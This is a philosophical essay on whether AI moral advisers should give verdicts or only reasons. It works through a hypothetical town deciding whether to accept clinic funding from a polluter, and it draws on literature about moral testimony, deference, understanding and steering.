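# Giving reasons versus giving verdicts in AI moral advice

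## What verdicts, reasons and steering are

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system that people consult about what they ought to do. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined one as a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. That was a thought experiment, but people now ask general-purpose chatbots such questions. A chatbot's designers have to decide whether it should state what to do or set out the considerations on each side and let the person reach a conclusion. The second approach seems to respect the person's judgment more, but the system still chooses which considerations to present, so it is unclear whether it steers people less or just steers them in a different way.

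### A clinic paid for by a polluter

Suppose a firm polluted a town's river for years and now offers to pay for a clinic. Residents currently travel an hour to see a doctor. The firm's name would go on the building. The council asks an AI system whether to take the money, and the system could reply in at least four ways:

- Bare verdict: "The town should accept the money."
- Verdict with reasons: "The town should accept the money. Sick people now travel an hour to see a doctor, and a clinic would end that. The gift will also help the firm's reputation, but this matters less."
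- Reasons only: "A clinic would spare sick people an hour's journey, and the firm owes the town something for the damage. On the other side, the gift would help the firm's reputation, and a council that depends on the firm may hesitate to fine it if it pollutes again."
- Questions only: "Would people who blame the river for their illness be willing to use this clinic? Would the council still fine the firm if it polluted the river again?"

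A verdict is a statement of what is right or what should be done, all things considered. A reason, or consideration, is a fact or principle that counts for or against an option without settling the matter alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. The humor is a reason to tell it, the embarrassment is a reason not to, and whether one ought to tell it depends on whether either reason outweighs the other. The hour's journey and the firm's reputation are likewise reasons for the council to weigh, and neither is a verdict.

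Reaching a verdict requires weighing the reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes morality as a function that takes considerations as inputs and gives verdicts such as "permissible" or "required" as outputs. The weight of a reason is how much it directly matters to the output. Two of the complications in adding up the weights on each side bear on advice. First, some facts matter only indirectly. If someone extracted a promise by threats, the threats may cancel the reason to keep it without being a reason to do anything else. If the firm is still polluting, that fact could work the same way, by weakening the thought that the gift makes amends. Second, on some accounts the weight of a reason varies with the alternative. The hour's journey is a strong reason to accept the money rather than refuse it. It is a much weaker reason to accept the money rather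 than sue the firm, an option none of the four replies mentions, because damages from a successful suit would also pay for a clinic.

That omission is an example of selection, the adviser's choice of which reasons to mention and which to leave out. Leaving out an option also leaves out the reasons for it. Weighting is how much the adviser makes each reason count, either explicitly, as in "This matters less", or implicitly, through order, length and wording. The reasons-only reply does it implicitly, by putting the patients first and stating that the firm "owes" the town while the council only "may" hesitate. The questions-only reply asserts nothing, but both of its questions raise problems with accepting.

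An adviser's lean is the option it favours, whether or not it gives a verdict. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested models on the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. When the prompt asked "Should I…?", OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to refuse. When it asked "Is it morally permissible…?", the same model gave the utilitarian answer, which favours saving more lives, 99 percent of the time. The two questions are not quite equivalent, because "permissible" is a weaker claim than "should". Still, someone who saw only the refusals would not have known how strongly the model's other answers favoured one side.

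### Taking an adviser's word

Moral testimony is someone's word that a moral claim is true, offered as grounds for believing it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls it pure when it is given without supporting reasons, as with the bare verdict on the clinic. The verdict with reasons is also testimony, but the council can consider the reasons too. The reasons-only reply contains testimony as well, though less obviously. It says that the firm owes the town something, which is itself a moral claim, and a councillor may accept it simply because the system asserts it. Dropping the verdict removes testimony about the conclusion but can leave testimony about the premises.

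Moral deference is believing a moral claim because someone else says so, without seeing for oneself why it is true. For Howell, whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains the belief. A councillor may first favour the clinic because the system recommended it, but she stops deferring once she sees the point about the hour's journey and holds her view on that ground. Fileva (2022) remarks in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* that an adviser's change of mind need not move a person who grasps the reasons, which suggests a way to tell whether someone is deferring. If the system reverses its recommendation the next day and the councillor's view changes with it, she was deferring. Many people will fall somewhere between, since someone can change her mind partly because the reasons are good and partly because she trusts the source, as Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) point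 out in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai draw a related contrast in *Rage Against the Authority Machines* between advisers that act as authorities and advisers that inspire. You can tell someone that it is raining, or you can point at the window so that she looks for herself. Giving a bare verdict is like telling her, and giving only reasons is closer to pointing. But the comparison makes reasons-only advice look slightly better than it is, because rain looks much the same from every window, while what she sees of a clinic depends on which window the adviser points to.

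Not all deference is equally worrying. Howell calls it empirical when the adviser's real advantage is in non-moral facts, such as how many patients a clinic would treat, and finds little wrong with it. Deference is derivative when the council tells the system what it values and asks which of those values prevails here, using the adviser as a kind of moral calculator. Howell considers this somewhat troubling, and more so if the council cannot tell which of its values produced the answer. The most troubling kind is foundational deference. The council would defer in this way if it accepted on the system's word that towns must never take money from polluters, when that principle followed from nothing it previously believed.

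Moral understanding is a grasp of why a moral claim is true. Hills breaks it into six abilities. A resident who understands why the town should accept the money can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason (the hour's journey) and give the reason when told the conclusion. She can also do both in a similar case, such as a brewery offering a school a sports hall. The claim must be true, so if the town ought to refuse, nobody can understand why it ought to accept. Hills thinks people acquire these abilities by practice and do not usually get them from being told.

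*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* disputes this account. It holds that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow because it misses the importance of first-hand experience. A resident who nursed a parent made ill by the river may see very well what is wrong with the firm's name over the door but be bad at explaining it. The objection seems fair, but Hills's list is useful for comparing kinds of advice because a researcher can check most of the abilities on it after the adviser has gone.

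### Steering and ordinary influence

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them. That influence alone is no objection to an adviser, since one that never changed anyone's mind would be useless. If a councillor reads that dependence on the firm could make the council slow to fine it, thinks this over and changes her vote, the advice has worked.

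An adviser steers a person when its influence leads her to a conclusion she would not have reached had it leaned the other way. If the point about fines would have come up whichever way the system leaned, and the councillor would have found it decisive regardless, the system influenced her without steering her. But if she would have voted to accept after hearing from a system that leaned towards accepting, the actual system steered her, even if everything it told her was true.

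Steering is different from manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often works covertly and bypasses deliberation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is concerned with systems that subvert a user's rational deliberation in a non-transparent way to benefit the system, its designers or a third party. Steering requires none of this. A well-meaning adviser that openly says "accept the money" may steer people a great deal without manipulating anyone. Steering makes people's conclusions about as good as the adviser's lean, so it doesn't lead them wrong when the lean is right.

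Some AI evaluations draw the line elsewhere. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, deducts three points when an assistant makes its own moral judgments in a way that could contradict a value the user has stated. It also deducts three points for subtler tactics, such as raising counterarguments the user didn't ask for. Equal deductions make sense if both behaviours push the user towards the assistant's lean. But an unrequested counterargument isn't steering if an adviser of either lean would have raised it, and the council might welcome it.

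To measure steering, researchers give similar groups of people advice that leans opposite ways and subtract:

steering = (share choosing an option after advice for it) − (share choosing it after advice against it)

The result is zero if the lean makes no difference overall, 100 percentage points if everyone goes along with it, and negative if people react against the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an experiment on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others. When the advice appeared to come from a moral adviser, steering was 57 points with an argument (75 percent minus 18) and 59 without one (78 minus 19). Both conditions included a verdict, so the comparison does not cover reasons-only advice. To cover it, a researcher would write two replies about the clinic that give reasons but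 no verdict, one from the perspective of an adviser who favours accepting and one from that of an adviser who opposes it.

Comparing people who got advice with people who got none would answer a different question. Suppose both replies mention that the firm's offer expires in a month, and that this alone persuades many residents to accept. A comparison with a group that got no advice would count that shift as an effect of the adviser. Subtracting one advised group's result from the other's cancels the shift, because it appears in both. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that people underestimate how much the adviser swayed them, so asking them is no substitute for the subtraction.

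The number describes groups, so it can be low when some people follow the advice and others resist it. It also depends on how skilfully the two replies are written. It doesn't measure whether people deferred or found the arguments convincing, so a study of moral understanding also needs other measures.

### Why the form of advice matters

Landes and colleagues argue that people can grow morally when they change their minds because the reasons convince them, while deferring can prevent or even reverse that growth. A councillor who votes for the clinic only because the system said so may do the right thing, but she will have to ask again when a quarry makes a similar offer next year. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai call the longer-run danger moral deskilling, in which people who stop exercising moral judgment gradually get worse at it. McGrath (2026), in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, sees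 the problem in the act itself, since someone who purely defers cannot do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

Society has a separate reason for concern, which would remain even if each person were content to defer. Fileva describes "collective moral governance", a practice in which every adult has a duty to exercise moral judgment and help correct the community's course. People's intuitions count as well as their arguments, and dissenters are useful because their willingness to object even when it harms them is evidence that something may be wrong. A town that debates the clinic this way can draw on many partly separate judgments. If all the residents consulted one adviser that steered them, a large majority may reflect little more than the adviser's own leaning. This would matter even more in a long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before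 making choices it cannot reverse.

### Three positions

One position is that an adviser should give reasons and leave the verdict to the person, because this steers less and gives moral understanding room to develop. A second is that an adviser should give its verdict, because people are sometimes biased or inexperienced where a good adviser is not, and because minimising the risk of doing wrong can require deferring to an expert. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) makes the first of these arguments about friends, and *Moral Deference* makes the second. A third position is that giving reasons without a verdict just moves the adviser's influence to the selection and weighting of reasons, where it is harder to notice.

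They part on these points:

- Whether people who receive a verdict with reasons follow the verdict or the reasons. Krügel and colleagues found that adding an argument made no significant difference, whereas in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) AI recommendations moved moral judgments more when reasoning came with them.
- Whether leaving out the verdict reduces steering, which few experiments have tested.
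- How far selection and weighting can change minds by themselves, and whether the reasons that AI systems leave out tend to fall on one side.
- Whether people can allow for a lean better when the adviser states it.
- How much a person's moral understanding is worth when a verdict would have got her to the right answer sooner or more reliably.
- Whether some form of advice between a list of reasons and a verdict does better than either.
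- Whether an answer that suits one town and one adviser still holds when the same system advises very many people.

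## The case for giving reasons and leaving the verdict to the person

The argument for withholding verdicts grew out of a dispute that predates chatbots about whether adults should take other people's word on moral questions. Philosophers call those who see something wrong with doing so pessimists about moral testimony, and those who don't optimists. Most pessimists accept that the speaker may be right, and may even know she is, but their complaint is about the person who takes her word.

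### What is wrong with taking a moral answer on trust

Howell is happy to depend on Google Maps in New York, but not on an imagined moral counterpart when he wonders whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal. He assumes that moral questions have objective answers and that some people know them. He still finds something wrong with depending on the app when its users know it is reliable, so distrust can't explain the problem. Manipulation can't explain it either. If a man with amnesia discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should believe it again. But if he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt the belief on that ground alone, although his past self had no motive to deceive him.

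McGrath takes this difference between moral and other questions as a fact that needs explaining. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* gives the example of Melanie, who asks Maggie for her position on vegetarianism but not for the arguments. Maggie thinks eating meat is wrong, and Melanie comes to think so too because Maggie is an expert on the matter. This is pure moral deference, because Maggie knows no relevant non-moral fact that Melanie doesn't. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, McGrath's puzzle is a problem for moral realists, who hold roughly that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks. In the clinic case, the town council would accept a chemist's report on the river without repeating the tests. If what the town ought to do is also a matter of fact, it is hard to see why the council shouldn't accept a reliable adviser's word on that too.

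Hopkins distinguishes two kinds of pessimism about moral testimony. Some pessimists say that testimony never gives the hearer moral knowledge, so the knowledge is unavailable. Others say that it can, but that a further norm makes the knowledge unusable. Hopkins prefers the second view. In a passage quoted in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, he grants that testimony might provide moral knowledge but says that "one should not exploit that resource," because people should grasp the moral reasons for themselves. If the only difficulty were knowing whom to trust, an AI adviser might remove it with a long record of good answers, but on Hopkins's view people still shouldn't rely on its verdicts without grasping the reasons.

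Nickel's rationale for such a norm is what he calls the recognition requirement. He holds that morality is meant to guide people through their own recognition of what it requires, so acting well requires understanding the moral claims one acts on. In his example, a friend asks you for a loan to pay the rent, and you suspect he will spend it on drugs. You ask your mother, who says to wait until he has got his life together, and you refuse the loan. When the friend asks why, "because my mother told me so" is a poor answer. A council that turned down the clinic would be in the same position if a resident with a sick child asked why and the only honest answer was that the system had advised it.

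Howell doubts that people who act on testimony must be acting for the wrong reason. Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally may tell the truth because lying is wrong, which is a good reason wherever she learned it. Howell thinks the defect is in the person's character instead. A belief taken on someone else's word may lack the feelings, motives and intuitions that normally go with it, and may not connect to the person's other beliefs. A councillor who believes on the system's word that the offer insults the people the firm made ill may feel no indignation on their behalf, and may not notice that she praised a similar gift last year. Hills replies that none of this is inevitable. The belief may fit well with the councillor's other beliefs, beliefs based on intuition can be isolated too, and a true belief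 is at least a start.

### Hills's six abilities at the clinic

Hills's six abilities give the most detailed account of what the deferring person lacks. Suppose the town ought to accept the money, and the hour's journey is the reason why. A resident understands this if she believes both of those things and, in the right circumstances, can do the following:

1. Follow someone else's explanation. A nurse tells a public meeting that some patients put off treatment because of the journey, and the resident sees how this supports accepting.
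2. Explain it in her own words. Her brother asks how the town could take anything from that firm, and she can answer without reading out what the system wrote.
3. Draw the conclusion from the reason. She knows about the offer and the journey but has had no recommendation from anyone, and she concludes that the town should probably accept.
4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason. The pupils at the school that the brewery wants to help now take a long bus ride to the nearest sports hall. She concludes that the school should probably accept.
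5. Supply the reason when she has the conclusion. She hears only that the council was right to accept, and she names the journey as the explanation and not, say, the firm's generosity.
6. Supply the reason in a similar case. She hears that the school was right to accept the hall and works out that the bus ride is why.

The brewery questions are the hardest to answer without understanding, because a resident who had only memorised the system's explanation of the clinic would have nothing to repeat about the sports hall.

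Hills values these abilities partly because they lead to true judgments in other cases. She also connects them with moral worth, which an action has when the agent does the right thing for the right reasons. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who means well but gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He acts rightly, but in her view his action lacks moral worth. Still, she thinks some people with poor moral judgment do better to find a person who can tell them what to do than to think for themselves. She compares them to someone who can't stop after one glass of wine, and so shouldn't try to copy a virtuous person who would stop there.

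Her account has trouble with people who lack understanding but don't seem to share the fault of a habitual user of Google Morals. Howell describes Ursula, who reliably does and feels the right thing but is bad at giving or following explanations, and Alastair, who argues skilfully from his own intuitions but has made a subtle mistake. Alastair's conclusion is false, so he can't understand why it is true. Fileva points out that people often trust their own intuitions without understanding them, as when they judge two versions of the trolley problem differently and can't say why, and few philosophers object. On Fileva's view, the problem with deferring is that the person relies on somebody else's understanding, not that they lack their own.

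Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, raises a more practical worry. Moral understanding is hard to achieve, so if the case against deferring rests on it, the case is weakest for the people least likely to achieve it. People with no training in philosophy would then have less reason to think for themselves. An AI that followed this reasoning would withhold its verdict from a philosophy graduate but give it to her untrained neighbour. Knutzen puts more weight on people's ability to justify their choices to each other. When residents ask why the council accepted, they want the reasons that actually moved it, and a councillor who deferred, whatever her education, can only look for reasons afterwards.

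### Passing on a belief and pointing something out

People can get help from others without deferring to them. Landes and colleagues contrast telling someone that it is raining with pointing at the window, a distinction they trace to the philosopher Paul Grice and to later work by Hills. In another of their examples, an investor knows that an investment is about to fail. She can tell her partner so or hand him the incriminating balance sheet. If he takes her word and later discovers that she is a liar, he loses his grounds for the belief, but he keeps them if he has read the balance sheet and it is genuine.

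A speaker can point someone to something without knowing it is there. For example, a biologist's colleague always jokes that her statistics are wrong. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a mistake. A chatbot could likewise lead someone to a moral truth whether or not it has beliefs or moral expertise, so using it to point things out is easier to defend than using it as an authority.

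But people can learn this way only what they can check. The council can see for itself that an hour is a long journey for a sick person. Even a reply that gives only reasons, though, has to include facts the council can't check, such as how many patients the clinic would treat, and the council has to trust the source for those.

### Authority machines and inspiration machines

Landes and colleagues apply this contrast to the design of artificial moral advisers. An authority machine gives users general principles or instructions for a particular case to accept at face value. An inspiration machine helps users make up their own minds. They recommend inspiration machines because they want advisers to make people morally better, in their motives as well as their conduct. A council that always followed an excellent authority machine might never make a wrong decision, but its members' motives might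 not improve.

Moral judgment might even get worse. Landes and colleagues take the idea of moral deskilling from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that moral skill depends on repeated practice in the right conditions. A council that lost access to its system might judge less well than before it had one. They compare this with constant use of GPS, which weakens people's sense of direction. They aren't much troubled by the loss of map-reading, since people may gain a more useful skill in exchange. But they regard moral skill as valuable in itself, so becoming a better cook or driver wouldn't make up for losing it. The evidence in this comparison comes from navigation, though, and moral practice may be harder to give up, since someone who asks a chatbot about the clinic still has to deal with her family and colleagues all day without one.

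The rule counts against some designs that look respectful. In one proposal, users rank their values and the system works out what they should do. The council might put health first and independence second, and get a recommendation based on that ranking. Landes and colleagues object that the council never has to question its ranking or see how it leads to the recommendation, so the council will tend to treat the system as an authority. They prefer Socratic advisers, which question users instead of telling them what to do.

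Phrasing advice as a question isn't enough to make an inspiration machine, because "Are you sure you want that firm's name on a clinic?" is nearly as clear a verdict as "Refuse." Conversely, Landes and colleagues allow an inspiration machine to assert that some action is right, as long as its design encourages users to treat the assertion as something to examine. That attitude looks hard to design for, because people ignore advice that they think isn't serious and may simply obey an adviser that they think is never wrong.

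### Whether a verdict displaces thinking

The pessimists criticise the hearer for deferring, so even if they are right, it doesn't follow that an adviser should withhold its verdict. If Melanie should have thought harder about eating meat, the fault is hers, and Maggie did nothing obviously wrong by answering her question. The argument for withholding verdicts also needs the premise that people who receive a verdict think less for themselves than they would have without it.

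This premise could easily be false. Howell's definition depends on whether someone else's word sustains a belief, and a verdict may only prompt one. Knutzen develops the point with Bernard Williams's example of a student who can't follow his professor's argument but accepts the conclusion on the professor's authority. In one sequel Knutzen imagines, the student keeps thinking until the reasoning makes sense to him, and from then on he holds the belief on his own grounds. In the other, he does no more work, and years later he still believes it because the professor said so. Knutzen finds the second case far more troubling. A councillor who reads "accept the money" on Monday and has found her own grounds by Friday's vote resembles the student who kept thinking.

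Some advice that contains a verdict seems to produce understanding straight away. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, because their lives matter more than his enjoyment, but he orders cuttlefish without knowing how intelligent they are. His sister tells him that he shouldn't eat cuttlefish because they're really smart. He now understands why he shouldn't, because he already had the reasons that make this fact matter. The paper calls such testimony cooperative, because the hearer's understanding depends heavily on their own earlier thinking. Fileva would instead say that once someone grasps the reasons, the belief no longer rests on testimony, even though testimony helped them reach it. On either description, the sister stated a verdict and Sascha came to understand it. A council that already worried about its independence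 might likewise understand the verdict if told, "Refuse, because you would hesitate to fine a firm that pays for your doctors."

There is also reason to think that verdicts displace thought. Landes and colleagues observe that moral reflection is tiring and accepting an answer is easy, so advice that looks like a settled fact gives users no reason to reflect. A resident who already has the verdict loses a chance to practise drawing it from the reasons, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. But the list also includes working back from a conclusion to the reason for it, and she can't practise that until someone gives her a conclusion. A teacher who says "The council was right. Why?" gives her better practice at this than one who lists the considerations.

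So the argument is much stronger against a bare verdict than against a verdict with reasons. Landes and colleagues aim the charge of authority mainly at advisers that recommend something without explaining why. If the adviser does explain, the argument depends on whether people who have read "accept the money" still weigh the reasons that follow. Philosophical argument can't settle that, because it is a question about how people behave. Withholding the verdict doesn't guarantee that anyone will think, either, since a council with ten minutes left in its meeting may just count the points on each side.

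Even if verdicts displace thinking, that would support giving reasons only as a default. Fileva and Knutzen both describe the norm against deferring as a presumption that urgency or high stakes can override. Sliwa, who defends deference, doesn't accept that there is anything wrong with it.

### Taking the reasons on trust

The main objection to this approach is that people can defer about reasons too, whether the reasons are openly moral premises, such as the firm's debt to the town, or plain facts. For example, it is a fact that the gift would help the firm's reputation, but listing this as a reason against accepting the gift adds a moral claim. A councillor who had never seen anything wrong with sponsors gaining a good name may come to believe that it counts against accepting just because the system listed it. Knutzen borrows a distinction from Eric Wiland between deferring about which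 reasons bear on an issue and deferring about how to weigh them, and reasons-only advice leaves room for both.

Two of Howell's characters are extreme examples of this. Sam has mastered both utilitarianism and deontology, a family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, and he can argue almost any case from either side. He asks Google Morals which theory is true and applies the answer. Urkel has no moral intuitions. He asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, or whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a race riot, and can then work out the rest and defend it at length. Both rely on the app for their conclusions, but Howell thinks that they have understanding by Hills's standard, and that Sam could meet her six conditions as well as any of us.

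By Howell's ordering, which ranks foundational deference as worse than derivative deference, taking a reason on trust may even be worse than taking a verdict on trust. A council defers only derivatively if it accepts a bare verdict worked out from its own values, but it defers foundationally if it accepts, without seeing why, a consideration it had never thought mattered.

Pessimists can reply that accepting something as a reason isn't the same as understanding it. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes a hedge fund manager who wants to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price. He can explain why this would be wrong, but he doesn't treat its wrongness as a reason not to do it. Dishaw concludes that he fails to understand how the wrongness bears on what to do. That kind of understanding requires a disposition to use the consideration correctly when deliberating,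 but not an explanation of why it is a reason. Suppose you remember on Sunday morning that you promised to help a friend move. You stop thinking about staying in bed and start thinking about what to wear for carrying furniture. You understand how the promise bears on your morning, even if you have no theory of why promises bind.

A councillor who first took the point about dependence on the firm on trust might come to understand it in this way. She might ask whether a regional agency could set the fines instead, drop the worry on learning that the firm will close its plant next year, and raise it again when a quarry offers to repair the roads. She could do much less of this with a bare verdict, because "refuse the money" doesn't indicate which changes in the situation would matter. The reply therefore shows an advantage of giving reasons over giving a bare verdict. A verdict with reasons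 has the same advantage, so this isn't a reason to leave the verdict out.

Dishaw's account does support reasons-only advice in another respect. Hills holds that nobody can understand why a false verdict is true, so a council that votes the wrong way after careful thought gets no credit for understanding why its choice was right. Dishaw describes Anna, a journalist who mistakenly decides to lie to her family about a dangerous trip. She correctly treats their sleepless nights as a reason to keep quiet and the lie as a reason not to, so she partially understands her situation. An adviser that leaves the verdict to the council risks a wrong vote, but on Dishaw's account the council may still have understood most of what mattered.

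The reply doesn't show that the councillor has stopped relying on the adviser's word. Urkel uses his reasons well too. Dishaw's conditions concern what a person does with a consideration, and the councillor could meet them while still trusting the adviser that the consideration matters. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* accepts this kind of dependence in another of its examples. A mother tells her daughter Sarah that hitting her brother is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Sarah understands why, but she would lose that understanding if she came to distrust her mother's moral advice.

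Reversing the advice tests for deference about premises as well as conclusions. If the councillor would drop the point about dependence when the system withdrew it, although the facts about the firm were the same, she is still deferring. If she would argue with the system, the reason has become her own. It would be unfair to demand that she justify it all the way down, since, as Howell says, nobody can do that for their basic moral judgments. Unlike Urkel, most people have intuitions of their own to check a suggested reason against, and the check is easy for familiar considerations such as illness or a broken promise. Checking weights is harder. A councillor may see clearly that dependence on the firm matters but have no firm sense of whether it matters more than an hour's journey, and so may reach "her own" verdict with the system's weights. She can also use the reasons well without knowing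 which ones the system left out. Two councillors could each understand everything their advisers told them and still vote opposite ways because the advisers had mentioned different things.

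## The case for giving a verdict

A person can understand the reasons they have heard and still make a bad decision, and a bad decision about the clinic would mainly harm patients who never asked for the advice. Defenders of verdicts start from this concern and argue that people often have good reason to rely on someone else's moral judgment. They think an adviser who withholds its conclusion deprives people of something they could use.

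### Ordinary moral advice

Sliwa thinks odd examples have made moral testimony look worse than it is. In one, Sam sees a child drowning, hesitates because he is wearing an expensive new suit, and phones a friend to ask what to do. Sam's problem is that he doesn't know something so obvious, and the phone call only shows this. Most requests for moral advice are different. Tom and Sara's parents are helping to pay for their wedding, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's family for more because his family is richer. Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. In both cases they ask a friend whose judgment they trust, which nobody finds strange.

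The couple could know that Tom's parents would happily pay and still wonder whether it was reasonable to ask, so they may want more than facts like how his parents would react.

The first of Sliwa's two reasons for relying on the friend is bias. The couple may be biased because they would save money if asking were fair, and people who notice a bias in themselves still don't know how large it is. If Susan tries to correct for loyalty to her friends, she may overdo it and treat harmless jokes as bullying. A councillor whose mother makes the hour's journey to the doctor every week may likewise suspect that this biases her view of the clinic. A list of reasons wouldn't help her much, because she would weigh them with the judgment she distrusts, but a verdict from someone with no stake in the matter might.

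The second ground is that moral judgment takes skill. Sliwa compares spotting unfairness to reading an X-ray. Beginners have to see many X-rays before they can tell signs of disease from harmless blotches, and someone who grew up with several siblings may have had more practice at judging what is fair. Relying on a skilled friend can also help people learn. A woman who can't tell when her emails sound rude may improve by asking about the ones she is unsure about. Pessimists fear that verdicts deprive people of practice, but practice also needs feedback, and a trainee who was never told which X-rays showed disease would learn slowly.

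These examples support moral testimony in general better than they support verdicts. Susan already believes that she should step in if her friends are bullying the girl. A friend who tells her "that's bullying" gives her a reason, and she draws the conclusion herself. In *Hermeneutical Advice*, Sliwa (2019) later called advice "verdictive" when it aims to settle what to do, and contrasted it with advice that helps people make sense of what has happened to them, as when a friend tells Max that the classmate who used his argument has stolen his idea. An adviser that never gave verdicts could still tell Max that, so the case for verdicts needs an argument about choosing what to do.

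### A duty to reduce the risk of doing wrong

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, supplies one. He thinks that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required. The argument, which also appears in *Moral Deference*, comes to this when applied to the clinic:

1. Other things being equal, people must minimise the risk that they will do wrong.
2. The adviser is more likely than the council to be right about the clinic, and the council has good grounds for thinking so.
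3. If the two disagree, the council therefore runs a smaller risk of doing wrong by following the adviser.
4. Nothing else counts strongly enough against following it.
5. So the council ought to follow the adviser, even if it can't see why the adviser is right.

In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz retells Enoch's own example, which concerns war. Emotion easily sways Enoch's views on military action, while a colleague judges more carefully. They have often disagreed at first about whether an action was permissible, and over time Enoch has come to agree with the colleague. When they next disagree, he has good reason to expect that he will change his mind again. If he sticks to his own opinion, he exposes other people to extra risk.

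Suppose the council faces a hundred decisions, each with two options, and would get 70 right by itself, while the adviser would get 90 right. The council would make 30 wrong decisions if it always used its own judgment and 10 if it always followed the adviser. Following the adviser would still mean giving up some correct decisions. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 34 times, and the council will be right in 7 of those cases. The adviser will be right in the other 27, so the council would still make 20 fewer wrong decisions overall by following it.

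But choosing between forms of advice requires comparing the adviser with a council that has read the adviser's reasons. If a good list of reasons raised the council's score from 70 to 85, withholding the verdict would lead to only 5 more wrong decisions. If the list raised the score to 95, following the verdict would make the council's decisions worse. Enoch's argument therefore supports giving verdicts mainly where reasons don't bring the council up to the adviser's level, which may happen when its errors come from bias.

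Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, describe a case in which a person's own reasoning, even with time to reflect, is less reliable than a moral expert's. Gillian is shipwrecked on an island at war. She must decide quickly whether to shoot strangers who may or may not mean her harm, and she wants to do what is right. She can carry a device that shows her a moral expert's beliefs, or take a pill that speeds up her own reasoning so she immediately reaches the conclusions she would have reached with time to reflect. Pessimists should allow the pill, since she would not be deferring to anyone. But if she chose it over the device, she would knowingly accept a higher chance of false moral beliefs, and Reisner and Van Weelden find that hard to justify in someone who wants to act rightly. A good reasons-only adviser resembles the pill more than the device, because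 it helps people reason well from the beliefs they already hold.

The example depends on a demanding definition of an expert, as someone whose every moral belief is significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's. A real adviser could be good on average but poor on questions about polluters. The adviser's 10 mistakes could also do more harm than the council's 30. Reisner and Van Weelden set this possibility aside by assuming that acting on true beliefs more often has no objectionable results overall, but the council can't assume that.

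### A verdict as a warning about one's own reasoning

A verdict can be useful even to people who refuse to defer to it. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair give the example of a diner who quickly works out that her share of a bill is £17.88, when the nine others at the table all get £17.99. She should be less sure of her figure, because their answers suggest that she made a mistake. This is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether someone has responded properly to the evidence on the question itself. The paper explores the view that nobody should form a moral judgment on testimony, but that people may sometimes revise one because of it.

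The usual objections to deference have little force against this. Suppose a councillor favours accepting the money for her own reasons, and becomes less sure when the adviser disagrees. She hasn't taken on any belief she doesn't understand. She also hasn't handed control of her moral thinking to someone else, which is the philosopher Roger Crisp's worry about testimony. She is checking how well her judgment is working, and self-government seems to require that. If someone reliable told her she had been on a mind-altering drug during the debate, she should trust her conclusion less, and nobody would call this a loss of autonomy.

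Fritz separates three responses to disagreement. The councillor could lower her confidence, suspend judgment, or switch to the adviser's view, and only switching would mean believing something because the adviser said it. Hills objects to more than switching. She regards testimony as a "rival basis" for belief, which is worthless at best, since the person needs the real reasons anyway, and may even do harm by keeping her from them. Fritz answers that this counts against holding a belief because of testimony, and that someone who merely becomes less confident isn't doing that.

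With the earlier numbers, the chance that the council is right rises from 70 percent to about 95 percent if the adviser agrees with it, and falls to about 21 percent if the adviser disagrees. A council that receives only a list of reasons does not learn whether the adviser agrees.

But 21 percent is awkward for anyone who wants to revise without deferring. A councillor can suspend a belief, but the council has to decide before the offer expires. It would be strange to accept the money while thinking that doing so was probably wrong, so the council must either find the mistake in its reasoning by then or defer. With a month left, it can look for the mistake, in which case the verdict has led to more thinking.

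This works only if the council has its own view to compare with the verdict and the adviser reached that verdict independently. Lee and colleagues tentatively add a condition about character. Bertie and Sally are equally reliable and both say that eating meat is wrong, but Bertie mostly eats steak. Lee and colleagues think his disagreement should trouble a meat-eater less than Sally's, perhaps because moral inquiry aims to get people to act rightly together. They admit that not everyone shares this intuition. It is also unclear how the condition would apply to a chatbot that only answers questions, since it has no conduct to compare with its opinions.

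### Verdicts that build on what people already understand

In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd goes further and argues that testimony can itself be a source of understanding. According to Boyd, this happens when the speaker says that something is so for a particular reason, the hearer already grasps a closely related claim and the reasons for it, and the hearer regards the speaker as trustworthy.

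The adviser might tell a council to refuse because the council would hesitate to fine the firm. A council that already worried about its independence would then meet the second condition, but one that had never thought about such conflicts could only take the adviser's word for it.

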